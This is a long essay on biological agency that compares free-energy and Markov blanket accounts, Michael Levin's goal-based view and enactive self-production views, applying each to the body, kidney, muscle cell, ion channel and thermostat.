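A conservative particle is one large enough for the random jostling of its parts to average out. Its most likely behaviour then has the lowest expected free energy, which is the expected surprise of its sensations minus the information it can expect to gain from them. The particle therefore appears to seek both its usual sensations and whatever would settle its uncertainty. In one simulation, an artificial observer had to work out whether a picture showed an upright, inverted or rotated face. It chose each of eight eye movements to gain as much information as possible, and it was no longer drawn to places it had just looked at.

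In strange particles, active states also cannot directly influence internal states. Such a particle can register its own movements only through their effects on its sensory states, as it registers everything else. Its internal states therefore represent a guess about its own actions as well as about the outside, and Friston and colleagues connect this with autonomy and agency. Their example is a fish that, to an observer, is searching for food. In the fish's own model, the water happens to carry it in a way that brings food to its mouth, and its movements make this belief come true.

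This is still a modest kind of agency, since the fish doesn't know that it is the one acting. Sandved-Smith and Da Costa (2024), in *Metacognitive particles, mental action and the sense of agency*, explain why. A strange particle has beliefs about its actions and about the outside but none about its own internal states, so it can't represent that those states cause its actions. To do that, it needs a second set of internal states that encodes beliefs about the first. One way to get this is with an inner particle that has its own blanket. The inner particle then contributes to a single agent's knowledge of itself, which is a different role for nesting than the one Kirchhoff and colleagues describe.

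Sandved-Smith and Da Costa also distinguish being a particle from being cognitive, which earlier papers had joined by definition. A blanket makes something a particle, but the particle is cognitive only if its internal states encode beliefs about the outside. This distinction makes it harder to defend the claim that a blanket is enough for agency.

The classification can count a rock as an active particle if we divide the rock's surface into an outer skin and a thin layer just beneath. The air acts directly only on the skin, and the core acts directly only on the layer beneath, so by the table of permitted influences the skin is sensory and the layer beneath is active. The rock is also big enough to be a conservative particle. It isn't a strange particle, because a strange particle's active states can't influence its internal ones directly, and in the rock they do, since heat flows both ways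 between the core and the layer around it. A row of beads on springs fails the same condition because all the forces are mutual. Of the four kinds, then, only strange particles are safe from the objection about rocks, and this is because of how their parts are connected, not because they have to weigh up the future.

### Simulated cells that expect a boundary

In 2018 Kirchhoff and colleagues conceded that their argument assumed nested blankets without showing that such nesting arises by itself. In *On Markov blankets and hierarchical self-organisation* (2020), Palacios, Razi and colleagues used a computer simulation to try to show that it does.

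They began with 16 identical cells, each with a blanket of its own. A cell can play one of three roles in the group (internal, active or sensory) and gives off a different chemical signal in each. It starts without a role and carries built-in expectations, or priors, about what it would sense in each one:

- An internal cell expects signals from internal and active cells but none from sensory cells.
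- An active cell expects signals of all three types.
- A sensory cell expects signals from sensory and active cells but none from internal cells.

The cells' signals fade with distance. Each cell infers its probable role from what it senses, releases the matching signal, and moves to where its predictions are correct. All three steps follow from minimizing free energy.

The cells ended up with one internal cell in the centre, a layer of active cells around it and sensory cells on the outside. Palacios and colleagues had not specified the number or position of each type of cell. The arrangement follows from both the expectations and the fading signals, since internal and sensory cells can avoid each other's signals only by keeping active cells between them. The separation is approximate because a signal that fades exponentially never reaches zero.

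The second simulation added a layer, representing 256 cells in 16 groups of 16. Palacios and colleagues simulated the individual cells of only one group and replaced the other 15 groups with averages, assuming they behave in the same way. Each cell now had to infer both its own role within its group and its group's role within the whole. The group's signal to the other groups was the average of its cells' signals. The groups arranged themselves into a core and two layers, just as the cells had. Roles within the group began to settle after the first time step. Agreement about the group's own role, which turned out to be an active one, took much longer, and at least one cell was unsure until the end.

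This is a proof of principle that blankets can form around groups of blanketed things when every member reduces its own free energy. But the priors of every cell already include the absence of signalling between internal and sensory cells that defines a blanket. Palacios and colleagues acknowledge this, describe the priors as carefully crafted, and deny that just any collection of free-energy-minimising parts would organise itself into layers. They assume that evolution supplies the priors in real organisms.

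The result is also sensitive to small changes in how fast the signals fade or how easily the cells move, which alter the final pattern and can produce more than one internal cell. Random differences in the starting positions did not matter, but cells that started too far from their final arrangement could fail to form a boundary. Palacios and colleagues explain that they simulated only the last stage of the process.

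The lack of any surroundings matters most for the question of agency. The finished whole has nothing to sense or act on beyond its outermost sensory cells, so it cannot be an agent even in the thin sense. The simulated group within it does have neighbours, although these are averages that it interacts with only through signals. The simulations support the claim that blankets can nest, but they don't test whether a nested whole acts.

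### The verdict on the five cases

Some of the verdicts in this table come from the literature. Kirchhoff and colleagues attribute a Markov blanket to every organ and cell. Friston and colleagues count people among the strange particles and credit a thermostat with only "a weak sort of sentient behaviour", by which they mean behaviour based on inference, not feeling. The other verdicts come from applying the definitions to cases that these papers don't discuss.

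| Case | Has a blanket, so at least a rudimentary agent | Chooses by predicted outcomes (adaptive) | Infers its own actions (strange) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human body | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kidney | Yes | No evidence | Perhaps, in its salt loop |
| Kidney muscle cell | Yes | No evidence | Not strictly |
| Ion-channel protein | Probably | No | No |
| Household thermostat | Yes | No | Depends on the design |

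The result is clearest for the ion channel. If a DNA molecule has a blanket, a channel protein presumably has one too. But thermal noise dominates the behavior of a single molecule, so the channel isn't conservative and can't be strange.

In a thermostat, the boiler affects the comparison of temperatures only by warming the room, so the thermostat has the connections a strange particle needs. Whether its internal state can stand for a belief depends on what information that state retains. A device that registers how far the reading is above or below the set point has a different internal state for each room temperature. One that registers only "too cold" has the same internal state at 12 °C as at 18 °C, so that state doesn't correspond to a single conclusion about the room's temperature.

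The salt loop in the kidney resembles the thermostat, since the macula densa detects the width of the arteriole only through its effect on the salt. The muscle cell meets the condition less well, because contraction uses up ATP, the cell's fuel, and so acts directly on the cell's interior. A strict reading would exclude the human body for a similar reason, since working muscles warm the blood and take sugar from it. Living things can meet the condition only approximately, and Friston and colleagues set no limit on how rough the approximation may be.

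Kirchhoff's requirement of adaptive inference separates the human body from the other four cases more convincingly, but applying it requires facts that a diagram of blankets doesn't contain. Friston and colleagues suggest that experiments might place "molecules, mice and men" in an order of sentience. A useful experiment on the kidney cell would test whether it predicts stretching or only reacts to it. Learning to contract before a stretch that comes at regular intervals would be a sign that the cell has a model of the future, while contracting only after its wall has stretched would not.

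## The view that parts are agents when they solve problems of their own, and the experiments behind it

Michael Levin, a developmental biologist at Tufts University, starts with what a system can achieve and then works out its boundary. To test whether a piece of tissue is an agent, he would disturb it and see whether it still reaches the same result. Levin (2019), in *The Computational Boundary of a “Self”*, defines an individual by the goals it can pursue. He uses "goal" in the engineering sense of a state that a feedback system works to bring about, which requires no conscious intention. The smallest agents are therefore simple homeostatic loops, and Levin thinks evolution built larger ones by joining and extending these loops.

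His measure of skill comes from the psychologist William James, who defined intelligence as reaching a fixed goal by variable means. James compared Romeo with iron filings drawn to a magnet. If a card is in the way, the filings stay pressed against it, but if a wall separates Romeo from Juliet, he climbs over it or finds a way round.

Levin and Resnik (2026), in *Mind Everywhere*, turn this idea into a long list of abilities. The two most basic are persistence (continuing towards a goal despite difficulties) and plasticity (reaching the goal from different starting points and being open to having the goal changed). More advanced agents have several means to the same end, find new ones, or move away from a goal for a while in order to reach it later. Levin and Resnik deny that they are panpsychists, because a lump of granite has neither of the basic abilities, though a thermostat has both.

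Levin also applies the idea of moving towards a goal to changes other than movement from place to place. If three genes can each be on or off, a cell has eight possible patterns of gene activity, and switching one gene moves the cell to a neighbouring pattern. Together the patterns form a "space", which is far larger in real cells because they have thousands of genes. There are similar spaces of physiological states and anatomical shapes. On this view, when a salamander's leg grows back, a group of cells is navigating the space of shapes towards a particular one.

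### How far a goal extends

Levin compares agents by the size of their goals. An agent's "cognitive light cone" contains the events that it can sense, remember, predict or try to change. The name comes from physics, where the light cone of an event contains everything that could affect it or that it could affect, given that nothing travels faster than light. A tick's cognitive light cone is tiny, because it senses only what is next to it and has little memory or foresight. A dog remembers a great deal but, according to Levin, can't care about what will happen in two weeks or several miles away. People plan decades ahead and sometimes for the whole planet.

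Several cognitive light cones can overlap in one body. Levin assigns separate cones to a swarm, the animals in it, their organs, their cells, and the gene networks inside the cells. Each layer can have its own goals, which may conflict with those of other layers. He would find these agents by identifying the set points at each layer and measuring how far away, in space and time, the layer senses and corrects events.

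This measure is inexact. Pezzulo and Levin (2026), in *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, say that the cone has many dimensions, including how complex the goals are and how many ways there are to reach them, and that a system can do well on one dimension and badly on another. A honeybee, for example, navigates over long distances but doesn't look far ahead. It may therefore be impossible to say which of two agents is larger. A heating system with sensors at both ends of a warehouse corrects temperatures a hundred metres apart, so its cone is far wider than a bacterium's, but few people would call it the more accomplished agent.

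It is harder to tell how far into the future the cells' goals extend. Levin says that the cells of a body pursue goals lasting for decades, because they maintain its organs for up to about 100 years, much longer than many of the cells live. But a thermostat can keep a house at 20 °C for thirty years by responding only to the current temperature. Cells could similarly maintain a tissue for a century just by dividing whenever they detected a gap.

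In *Carving teleology at its joints*, Beni and Friston (2024) make a related objection. Levin's conception of goals seems "monolithic" to them because it puts cells that organise themselves into an organ on the same continuum as an animal that plans. Like Kirchhoff and colleagues, they would reserve the fuller kind of agency for systems with a model of the consequences of different actions. They doubt that cells building an organ have the same kind of agency as a whole organism.

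### Reaching the usual result by an unusual route

When a tadpole turns into a frog, its eyes and jaws move to new positions. Levin describes experiments in which researchers disturbed tadpoles so that these organs started in the wrong places. The organs moved along abnormal paths and stopped when they had formed a largely normal frog face.

These experiments rule out the simplest explanation of metamorphosis, that each organ moves by a fixed amount. Suppose an eye normally moves 2 mm forward, and in a disturbed tadpole it starts 1 mm too far back. If it moved the usual 2 mm, it would end up 1 mm too far back. To end in the right place, it has to move 3 mm, so something must make its movement depend on its position.

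That is good evidence of error correction, but it doesn't show that the tissue contains a stored plan of a face. The organs might move until the forces and chemical signals from their neighbours balance, just as a marble released anywhere on the side of a bowl settles at the bottom. The frog's face would then be the arrangement in which the organs settle. Levin's definition allows for this, because he says that one can model a goal-directed system as having attractors, which are states it moves towards from many starting points.

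Newt kidneys are a better example of a new route. In the 1940s, the embryologist Gerhard Fankhauser studied newts that had extra sets of chromosomes and larger cells than usual. A cross-section of a normal newt's kidney tubule shows a ring of 8 to 10 cells around a central channel. Pezzulo and Levin explain that when the cells are larger, fewer of them form the ring, and the tubule keeps its normal size. When the cells are enormous, a single cell bends around itself and leaves a channel in the middle.

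A fixed procedure would not give this result. If it always put eight cells in a ring, cells twice as wide would make a ring with twice the circumference. The mechanism changes too, since a ring of many cells depends on communication between neighbours, while a lone cell has to bend its internal skeleton. This seems to fit James's idea of a fixed goal reached by varying the means.

There are two reasons for caution. The route may be new for a newt's kidney, but other animal cells already use it, since a single cell often wraps around the whole channel of the smallest blood vessels. It is also unclear whether the tubule has a target width of its own. These newts had normal-sized bodies despite their large cells, so the surrounding tissue may have limited how wide the tubules could grow.

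Levin and Resnik's example of problem-solving in gene activity is a planarian, a flatworm that can regrow its whole body from a fragment. Barium blocks the channels through which potassium leaves cells, and a planarian's head quickly degenerates when the worm is exposed to it. The worm then grows a new head that works normally in barium. In the new head, a handful of genes are more active than before.

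Levin and Resnik are impressed by how quickly the cells find these genes. If the solution were to turn up five particular genes out of 20,000, there would be about 27 billion billion possible sets, too many for the cells to find the right one by trying them at random. And if barium is a completely new problem for the species, as Levin and Resnik believe, the cells can't have inherited a response to barium in particular. But barium blocks potassium channels, which changes the voltage across the membrane. Other kinds of stress change it too, so the worm may have inherited a general response to such changes. To show that the cells searched for a solution, researchers would need to observe them trying genes that didn't help and then abandoning them.

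### Where the target comes from

A part can reach a target by a new route without the target being its own. Levin (2023), in *Bioelectric networks*, says that the cells of a body together create a being whose goals and memories belong to the whole and not to its parts. Some of the experiments he reports support that statement better than they support the view that the parts are agents.

What a group of cells builds depends partly on what it is attached to. If an experimenter grafts a salamander's tail onto its side, for example, the tail slowly turns into a limb. The rest of the body has changed what the tissue builds, much as nerves can change the range over which a kidney holds its blood flow steady. Separating cells can also change what they build. When an experimenter cuts an early embryo in half, each half can develop into a complete animal.

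Groups of cells can also settle on one of two outcomes. In a frog embryo, cells on the left of the midline normally turn on different genes from cells on the right, which places the heart and gut correctly. Experimenters can disrupt this process so that each side takes on a left or right identity at random. Levin emphasises that all the cells on one side then take on the same identity instead of forming a mixture. If 100 cells each chose independently with even odds, they would all agree about one time in 10³⁰.

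The cells must therefore influence one another or respond to a shared signal. Levin describes this as a decision by a coherent unit. But each atom in a piece of cooling iron affects its neighbours, so the atoms in a small region also line up in the same direction, and which direction depends on chance. This kind of agreement shows that the parts are strongly connected, but not whether the group has a goal.

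The clearest evidence of a stored target also comes from planarians. A fragment from the middle of a worm normally grows a head at the front and a tail at the back. Researchers in Levin's laboratory briefly treated fragments with drugs that disturb electrical communication between cells, and some grew a head at each end. When the researchers later cut these two-headed worms in plain water, the pieces again grew two heads, although their genes had not changed. Even some treated worms that looked normal, with one head, could produce two-headed worms when cut again.

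Levin and Resnik explain such results by saying that the tissue stores an electrical memory of what to build after an injury. The normal-looking worms are important for this explanation because they have one head, yet something about their tissue already makes two heads likely after the next cut. The proposed memory is like a thermostat's dial, which someone can read or change while the room stays at the old temperature. A fragment also keeps this target after it is separated from the rest of the worm, unlike a salamander's tail, which changes to suit the body it is on.

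But a lasting electrical state need not involve a goal, since a light switch also stays where someone puts it. The worm's case is stronger because the electrical state guides growth towards a whole, working structure, and the growth stops when the structure is complete.

### Cancer as a narrowing of goals

Neighbouring cells share electrical states through gap junctions, channels that directly connect their interiors. Levin (2022), in *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, compares this to a regulated fusion of the cells. An ion that passes through a gap junction comes straight from the neighbour's interior, and a Markov blanket rules out that kind of direct influence. The two cells therefore no longer have separate blankets, unless one counts the fluid near the junction as part of the blanket. Levin reaches a similar conclusion without using blankets. He says that a cell keeps a self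 of its own only as far as it restricts the information coming from its neighbours.

Joined cells can sense and act over greater distances than single cells. Levin describes cancer as the reverse of this process. When a cell closes its gap junctions, it loses contact with the network that builds and maintains organs. Its goals shrink to what is good for one cell, such as dividing and moving towards food, and the rest of the body becomes part of its surroundings. Its time horizon also shrinks, since a tumour can kill the body, and so itself, within a year. Levin thinks that all cells work for themselves but that a normal cell's self includes the whole body, so he denies that cancer cells are more selfish than normal ones.

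This account predicts that disrupting electrical communication can cause cancer and restoring it can prevent cancer. The inside of a resting cell is electrically negative compared with the outside. Levin reports that when researchers made a certain group of cells less negative in genetically normal tadpoles, the animals' pigment cells began to spread through the body like a melanoma. In any one tadpole, either all the pigment cells changed or none did. Conversely, human cancer genes that normally cause tumours in tadpoles did so less often when researchers made cells more negative, using extra ion channels or light-sensitive ones. His laboratory later found that the voltage of distant cells also affects tumours, and that gap junctions carry signals with this effect.

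These experiments provide good evidence that cancer depends on signals between cells as well as on damaged genes. They provide weaker evidence that cells have goals. Biologists usually explain the growth of tumours by natural selection among the body's cells, in which the lineages that divide fastest become the most common. That explanation doesn't require each cell to have a goal, broad or narrow, and it allows for voltage to affect cell division. Levin's account would gain more support if reconnecting tumour cells caused them to rebuild the missing part of an organ, because selection for fast growth would not predict this.

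### Cells without a body, and genes without a cell

If a part has goals of its own, we might expect to see them once it is separated from the whole. Xenobots are small clumps of cells taken from frog embryos. The cells form a ball, and many of these balls grow cilia (tiny beating hairs) and swim. Researchers make anthrobots in a similar way from adult human airway cells. They don't change the cells' genes to produce these new shapes.

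Levin and Resnik's example of novelty is the way xenobots multiply. In a dish with loose frog cells, swimming xenobots push the cells into piles, and some of the piles develop into new swimming xenobots. No frog reproduces like this. But the experimenters supplied the loose cells, and anything moving around a dish will tend to sweep loose material together. In a body, beating cilia move mucus along a surface, and the same beating will push a free ball of cells through water. Swimming therefore shows that cells can do new things outside the body, but not that swimming is their target. Experimenters could test for a target by blocking the usual way xenobots make piles and checking whether they make them in another way.

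At an even smaller scale, simulated gene networks can show a form of Pavlovian conditioning. Pavlov rang a bell whenever he fed a dog, until the bell alone made the dog salivate. Levin and Resnik cite studies in which a gene network starts responding to a stimulus it previously ignored, after receiving it together with one that already triggers the response.

Two genes are enough to show how this can happen. Suppose that drug A turns on a response gene, while drug B at first has no effect by itself. If both drugs arrive together, they turn on a memory gene, which then keeps itself on. While the memory gene is on, drug B also turns on the response gene. So after the two drugs have arrived together once, B alone produces the response, although no connection in the circuit has changed.

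This is learning in the sense that past experience changes later behaviour, and it requires neither neurons nor new connections. But the circuit has no goal, because it gains nothing from turning on its response gene and doesn't correct any deviation. The results also come from models, so experiments would have to show whether real cells learn this way and whether the learning helps them.

### The heart and the gut without the brain

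Organs have had less attention than cells in this debate, but there is good evidence of what they can do alone. When surgeons transplant a heart, they cut its nerves, but it still beats because it has its own pacemaker cells. At rest it beats about 100 times a minute, faster than usual because the nerve that normally slows it has been cut. During exercise it speeds up later than a normal heart would, because it relies on adrenaline arriving in the blood.

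A transplanted heart also matches its output to the amount of blood it receives. If the right side pumped 1 ml more per beat than the left, an extra 60 ml of blood would collect in the lungs after 60 beats. Instead, the extra blood flows from the lungs into the left side and stretches its muscle, which makes the muscle contract more strongly. The left side's output rises until it equals the right side's. This balance is called a settling point because it results from the muscle's response to stretch, without any target level (a set point) for the heart to compare its output with.

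The gut has its own nervous system. If an experimenter keeps a length of intestine alive in warm, oxygenated fluid and puts an object inside it, the wall contracts behind the object and relaxes in front of it, which moves the object along. The intestine senses the stretch the object causes, and moving the object along removes that stretch. This is negative feedback, with the sensor and the actuator in the same organ.

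The gut does badly on James's test, however. Surgeons sometimes cut out a short length of a patient's intestine and sew it back in reversed to slow the passage of food. This works because the reversed piece keeps pushing in its original direction, against the rest of the gut, much as the filings keep pressing against the card. If its target were to move food through the body, it would have to change its behaviour in its new position, but it doesn't.

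### Can anyone test for agency?

DiFrisco and Gawne (2025), two theorists of biology, think it is a mistake to attribute agency to cells, tissues or most organisms. In *Biological agency*, they argue that the concept produces no predictions of its own, because the same behaviour fits many possible goals. If a stem cell turns into a muscle cell, a biologist may say that this was its goal, but if it dies instead, the biologist could just as well say that its goal was death. A definition of goals based only on persistence and plasticity also seems to include outcomes that hardly anyone would call goals. For example, all multicellular animals tend towards death from many starting points, and most things tend to end up near the ground.

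DiFrisco and Gawne hold that goal-directedness in simple organisms is adaptation. Natural selection explains the adaptations, and feedback mechanisms explain how each one works. In their view, only animals with complex nervous systems have goals in a stronger sense. Saying that a wound heals because the tissue has the goal of healing adds nothing to an account of clotting, inflammation and cell division, and it doesn't predict when healing will fail.

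They also reject the argument that agency must come in degrees because evolution is gradual. Birds evolved gradually from dinosaurs that couldn't fly, but it wouldn't help to say that those dinosaurs flew to a lesser degree. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports DiFrisco's view that agency is a psychological concept that people have traditionally used to talk about human behaviour.

Part of this criticism targets researchers who believe that neither mechanisms nor natural selection can explain agency. Levin and Resnik don't believe this, and expect ordinary chemistry to underlie every example. The science writer Philip Ball makes a similar defence in *A response to 'Biological agency'*, where he compares agency to photosynthesis, which is real even though it consists of molecular processes. Natural selection explains why foxes chase hares, but explains little about how a particular fox decides when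 to turn or give up. Ball adds that biologists already assume goals when they describe how cells correct errors in copied DNA, because there can't be an error unless something counts as correct.

Ball is right that explaining where an ability came from doesn't explain how it works. But DiFrisco and Gawne could reply that studying the mechanism is enough for that. They also ask for something harder to provide, a sign of the goal that can be measured separately from the behaviour it is supposed to explain. The planarian experiments come closest to providing one. If an electrical pattern in a normal-looking worm shows how many heads will grow after the next cut, then researchers can measure the target before they make the cut. A critic may answer that this pattern is simply a mechanism. The two sides would then agree about what happens in the worm, but not about whether "goal" is a good name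 for the pattern.

Levin and Resnik's main reply is that thinking in terms of goals led to the discoveries. They say that a biologist could know all the relevant genes and proteins and still not think of looking for these abilities, but researchers who treated tissues as problem-solvers looked for them and found them. They also point to how little instruction the tissues needed. In one experiment, a treatment during the first 24 hours led a frog to regrow a leg over the following year and a half, with no further intervention.

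A small cause with a large effect is not enough to show agency, since a match can start a forest fire. The frog's leg is more impressive than a fire because growth ends in a particular structure. Nobody can rerun the history of this research to see whether people with a purely mechanical interest in voltage would have tried the same treatments. Many of the voltage experiments come from Levin's own laboratory, so the argument would be stronger if independent groups succeeded by following his approach.

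Even if goal language did lead to the discoveries, it could be useful without being literally true. Bourrat and Barron (2026) make this distinction in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*. They don't think the heart is a good candidate for having goals, but saying that it is for pumping blood is a convenient summary and can suggest experiments. Such language can also mislead. Biologists once thought that worker bees served their queen, which hid how much the workers control her.

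### The verdict on the five cases

The table's verdict on the thermostat is Levin and Resnik's own. The other verdicts come from applying the three questions from the experiments to cases that their papers don't settle.

| Case | Keeps something near a target | Can reach the target by a new route | The target is its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human body | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kidney | Yes | During growth, in newts | Only partly |
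| Kidney muscle cell | Yes | Unknown | For its own survival, but perhaps not for wall tension |
| Ion-channel protein | No | No | No |
| Household thermostat | Yes | No | No, its owner sets it |

By Levin's standard, the human body, the kidney, the muscle cell and the thermostat are all agents, though to very different degrees. The ion channel is not an agent by itself, since it opens when something stretches it and doesn't correct anything. But Levin attributes goals to circuits of molecules inside cells, so a circuit that included the channel might be an agent.

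The newt experiments are the best evidence that the kidney is an agent, but they concern how it grows. In an adult, the two loops that regulate blood flow repeat familiar responses. Levin and Resnik concede that a causal account that doesn't mention agency might best explain low-level goal-directedness such as homeostasis, and such an account seems to fit the adult kidney well.

Bourrat and Barron propose a test that bears on the last column. They imagine isolating a part, moving it elsewhere in its normal environment, and asking whether it could maintain itself and reproduce. Many cells could for a time. An organ usually couldn't unless a surgeon reconnected its blood supply, and a gene couldn't because it needs to be in the right place among the cell's copying machinery. The test therefore favours the muscle cell over the kidney, even though the kidney is larger and regulates more.

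Passing the test shows only that a cell might have the goals of survival and reproduction. The tension that a muscle cell maintains in an artery wall may still serve the body more than the cell. To test whether the cell can find a new route to the same tension, experimenters could block the stretch-sensitive channels it normally uses and see whether it eventually regains control by making more of another kind of channel. If it did, it would resemble the planarian in barium; if it never did, it would be more like the thermostat, which stops working when its thermometer breaks.

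## The view that an agent must produce and maintain itself

In the organisational and enactive tradition, a system must produce and maintain itself to be an agent. A living cell meets this condition because it continually replaces its sensors, its other proteins and its membrane, whereas a thermostat can't make itself a new thermometer. The tradition grew out of the work of the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, who in the 1970s described living things as autopoietic, meaning self-producing. Enactivists extended the idea to the mind, which they see as something an organism does as part of maintaining itself.

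### Three conditions for agency

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde begin *Defining Agency* (2009) by describing an agent as a system that does something by itself, according to a goal or norm, in some environment. They expect everyone to accept this description, and they derive three conditions from it, which they call individuality, interactional asymmetry and normativity.

An individual marks itself off from its surroundings through its own activity. A gas in a bottle fails this condition because the glass holds it together. A desk with its lamp, pen and computer also fails, because it is one "workplace" only to the person who uses it. Barandiaran and colleagues argue that an agent's boundary can't come from an observer, because the observer is also an agent and would need another observer to draw its boundary, and so on. But the regress stops once one observer has marked itself off, and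 that observer could draw the boundaries of all the others, so the argument doesn't show that every agent must mark itself off.

Interactional asymmetry means that the system is the active source of what passes between it and its environment. When water seeps into a cell by osmosis, the cell isn't acting, even if the water benefits it. When a cat moves her kittens closer to warm them, the kittens benefit, but only the mother acts.

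It is harder to say what makes something the active source. Energy is a poor guide, because a gliding bird lets the wind do most of the work. Correlations don't help much either, since someone who dives off a cliff and someone who falls off it move through the air in almost the same way. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore look at what changes the conditions of the interaction:

- dS/dt = F(S, E), under conditions Q
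- dE/dt = G(S, E), under conditions Q
- Δp = H(S), for some p in Q, during a limited time T

S is the state of the agent and E the state of its environment. The first two equations are symmetrical, with each side affecting the other. The third is asymmetrical because the agent's state changes some of the conditions under which the two interact. For the diver, p is contact with the ground. A few muscle movements end that contact, and gravity causes nearly all the motion afterwards. If a gust of wind had ended it, the change in p would not have come from S. A thermostat seems to meet this requirement, because it switches the boiler on and off.

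Normativity means that the activity can succeed or fail by a standard that comes from the system. A Parkinson's tremor comes from the person's own muscles, but it isn't an action, because the person has no norm that it can meet or fail to meet. Living things have norms because they are precarious. Their parts decay, so some events help them continue and others destroy them.

A bacterium that swims towards food meets all three conditions. It builds its own membrane, it changes direction by changing how its flagella rotate, and it would starve if it always swam the wrong way. Under this definition, agency is relative to a particular interaction, so the same person is an agent when swimming but not when trembling. The system's influence on that interaction must also help maintain some of the processes that make up the system.

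### Closure of constraints

To count as an individual, a system must be a network of processes in which each depends on another, supports another, and would run down if cut off from the rest. A candle flame seems to qualify, because its heat vaporises wax, the vapour burns, and the burning produces heat.

Philosophers of biology such as Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio have a stricter idea that excludes the flame. They distinguish processes from constraints, which steer a process and stay much the same while it runs. An enzyme is a constraint because it can convert thousands of molecules a second and come out unchanged. It still breaks down within days or weeks, so the cell has to replace it. A system has closure of constraints when its constraints depend on one another for their production and upkeep. In a cell, enzymes make the molecules of the membrane, and the membrane keeps the enzymes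 close enough together to work. The flame lacks this closure because it burns up its wick without making a new one.

Closure allows matter and energy to enter and leave. *A Matter of Time* (López-Díaz and Gershenson, 2026) emphasises that organisms take in both throughout their lives. But organisms must themselves produce the constraints that channel this flow. Closure can't be observed at a single moment, because each constraint acts on one timescale and needs replacing on another.

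### How closure separates the layers

Bodies, organs, cells and proteins can all have Markov blankets, but not all of them produce and maintain themselves, as closure requires. An ion channel doesn't build or repair ion channels. The cell assembles it, later breaks it down, and replaces it. The cell does this for all of its proteins, including the ones that do the assembling.

Organs are less straightforward. The kidney's cells rebuild its tubes and vessels, but they need blood from the heart, and the heart would stop if the kidneys no longer removed potassium from the blood. Barandiaran and colleagues assign a supporting process to the environment only if it doesn't depend on the system in return. The heart does depend on the kidneys, so both belong to one network, along with the lungs, gut and liver, and the system that maintains itself is the whole body.

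Awkwardly, the argument implies that removing one of a person's kidneys would change the status of the other. People can live with one kidney, so in someone who has two, the heart doesn't depend on either in particular, and each would count as separate from the heart until the other was removed. A defender could appeal to the kidney's norms instead, because much of the blood flow it regulates is for filtering the body's blood, not for the kidney's own upkeep.

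Barandiaran and colleagues expect most natural agents to combine several scales of autonomy, such as metabolic, immune and neural ones. The networks they describe can consist of chemical reactions, tissues, organs, patterns of brain activity or social habits. An agent can therefore contain other agents, but these need not match the layers of anatomy, since the immune system runs through the whole body.

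They also require the regulation to come from the system as a whole. A subsystem that follows a fixed norm, whatever state the rest of the system is in, acts as an external constraint on the agent, even if it is inside the agent's body. If a feedback loop in the kidney worked this way, its narrowing of an arteriole would not be an act of the kidney or of the person. Real kidney loops only partly fit this description, because nerves and hormones adjust them to the state of the body.

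### Four hard cases

Barandiaran and colleagues don't rule on the following cases, but their definition and the idea of closure suggest an answer to each.

**Cultured cells.** Cells in a laboratory dish keep rebuilding themselves if someone provides food, warmth and oxygen. On this view, needing these supplies doesn't rule them out as agents, because every organism needs supplies. Many animal cells also need chemical signals from other cells, and dismantle themselves when the signals stop. A cultured cell therefore acts when it takes in food but not when it dismantles itself, because dismantling maintains nothing in the cell. Inside a body, the same self-destruction can protect the organism, so it would be part of the organism's regulation.

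Mitochondria produce most of the ATP that a cell relies on for energy. They descend from free-living bacteria, and they still divide and carry some DNA. In humans, this DNA codes for only 13 of the roughly one thousand kinds of protein in a mitochondrion, and the rest of the cell makes the others. A mitochondrion has two membranes and could easily have a Markov blanket, but it has no closure of its own. Its bacterial ancestors presumably did, so a system can stop being an agent when it becomes part of another system.

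**Immune cells.** A neutrophil, a common kind of white blood cell, crawls up a chemical trail towards bacteria, much as a bacterium swims towards food. The neutrophil builds its own membrane and enzymes, so it is an individual. But swimming feeds the bacterium, while the hunt often kills the neutrophil, and some neutrophils burst and release their DNA as a net. Under the definition, the hunt is therefore an act of the body or its immune system, whereas the bacterium's swimming is its own act.

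A human red blood cell loses its nucleus and its protein-making machinery as it matures, then circulates for about 120 days. During that time it breaks down glucose for energy and pumps out sodium, which stops it from swelling and bursting. Each process supports the other and would run down without it, so the cell arguably meets Barandiaran and colleagues' condition for individuality. But it doesn't have closure of constraints, because it runs on machinery that an earlier cell made and can't replace even one worn-out pump. The two versions of the view therefore give different results for red blood cells.

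### Persisting and producing

The free energy account starts from the fact that some things persist behind a boundary. Enactive critics object that a thing can persist without producing anything. López-Díaz and Gershenson adopt this objection, drawing on critiques by Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer (2022) and Nave (2025). They argue that a cell produces and repairs its membrane, while a Markov blanket is a statistical pattern in a model of the cell. The pattern doesn't explain why there is a membrane, or how the membrane survives while its molecules are replaced. They also report Nave's worry that using a blanket to explain autonomy is circular, because the explanation presupposes the organised system that the blanket was meant to identify.

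Kirchhoff and colleagues had offered a possible answer in 2018, before either critique appeared. Enactivists call a network of processes operationally closed if the processes sustain one another and so form a unit. Kirchhoff and colleagues think a Markov blanket expresses this idea statistically, because in both cases the surroundings can influence the system without being part of it. They also use the blanket to resolve what Varela called the paradox that a living thing must separate itself from its environment yet stay coupled to it for energy. In their account, the blanket both separates inside from outside and connects them.

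This explains how something can be both separate and coupled, but it is equally true of things that produce nothing. Kirchhoff and colleagues claim that any system with a blanket will contain recurrent processes of self-generation. Their own example of the two pendulums is a counterexample, since the beam that forms the blanket existed before the pendulums started swinging, and neither pendulum maintains it. Their further requirement of adaptive active inference doesn't establish self-production either, because it concerns what a system predicts rather than what it makes.

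A blanket leaves out whether a system produces and maintains itself, as a comparison with the three beads on springs shows. Let μ now be the amount of enzyme in a very simple cell, b the amount of membrane, and η the amount of an outside substance, each measured as a deviation from its usual level. Enzymes decay, but more membrane retains more of them. The membrane decays too, and both the enzymes and the outside substance help to rebuild it. If the membrane also releases some of that substance, the equations for small deviations can be exactly the same as those for the beads, and the blanket is then the same too.

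If we remove the left-hand bead completely, the other two still exist, whereas removing the enzymes makes the membrane gradually disappear. With a tenth of it decaying each day and too little replacement, less than half would be left after a week. A supporter of the free energy principle could write a fuller model that includes this collapse. But the production would then be in the model's equations, and we still couldn't identify it from the blanket alone.

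### Four things that "agency" can mean

López-Díaz and Gershenson think that much of the confusion comes from using one word for four different things:

- Autonomy is the regeneration of a system's own constraints while matter and energy flow through it.
- Goal-directedness is a bias towards changes that keep the system viable.
- Agency is the adjustment of a system's dealings with its environment in the light of possible futures, by means of an internal organisation that the system itself produces.
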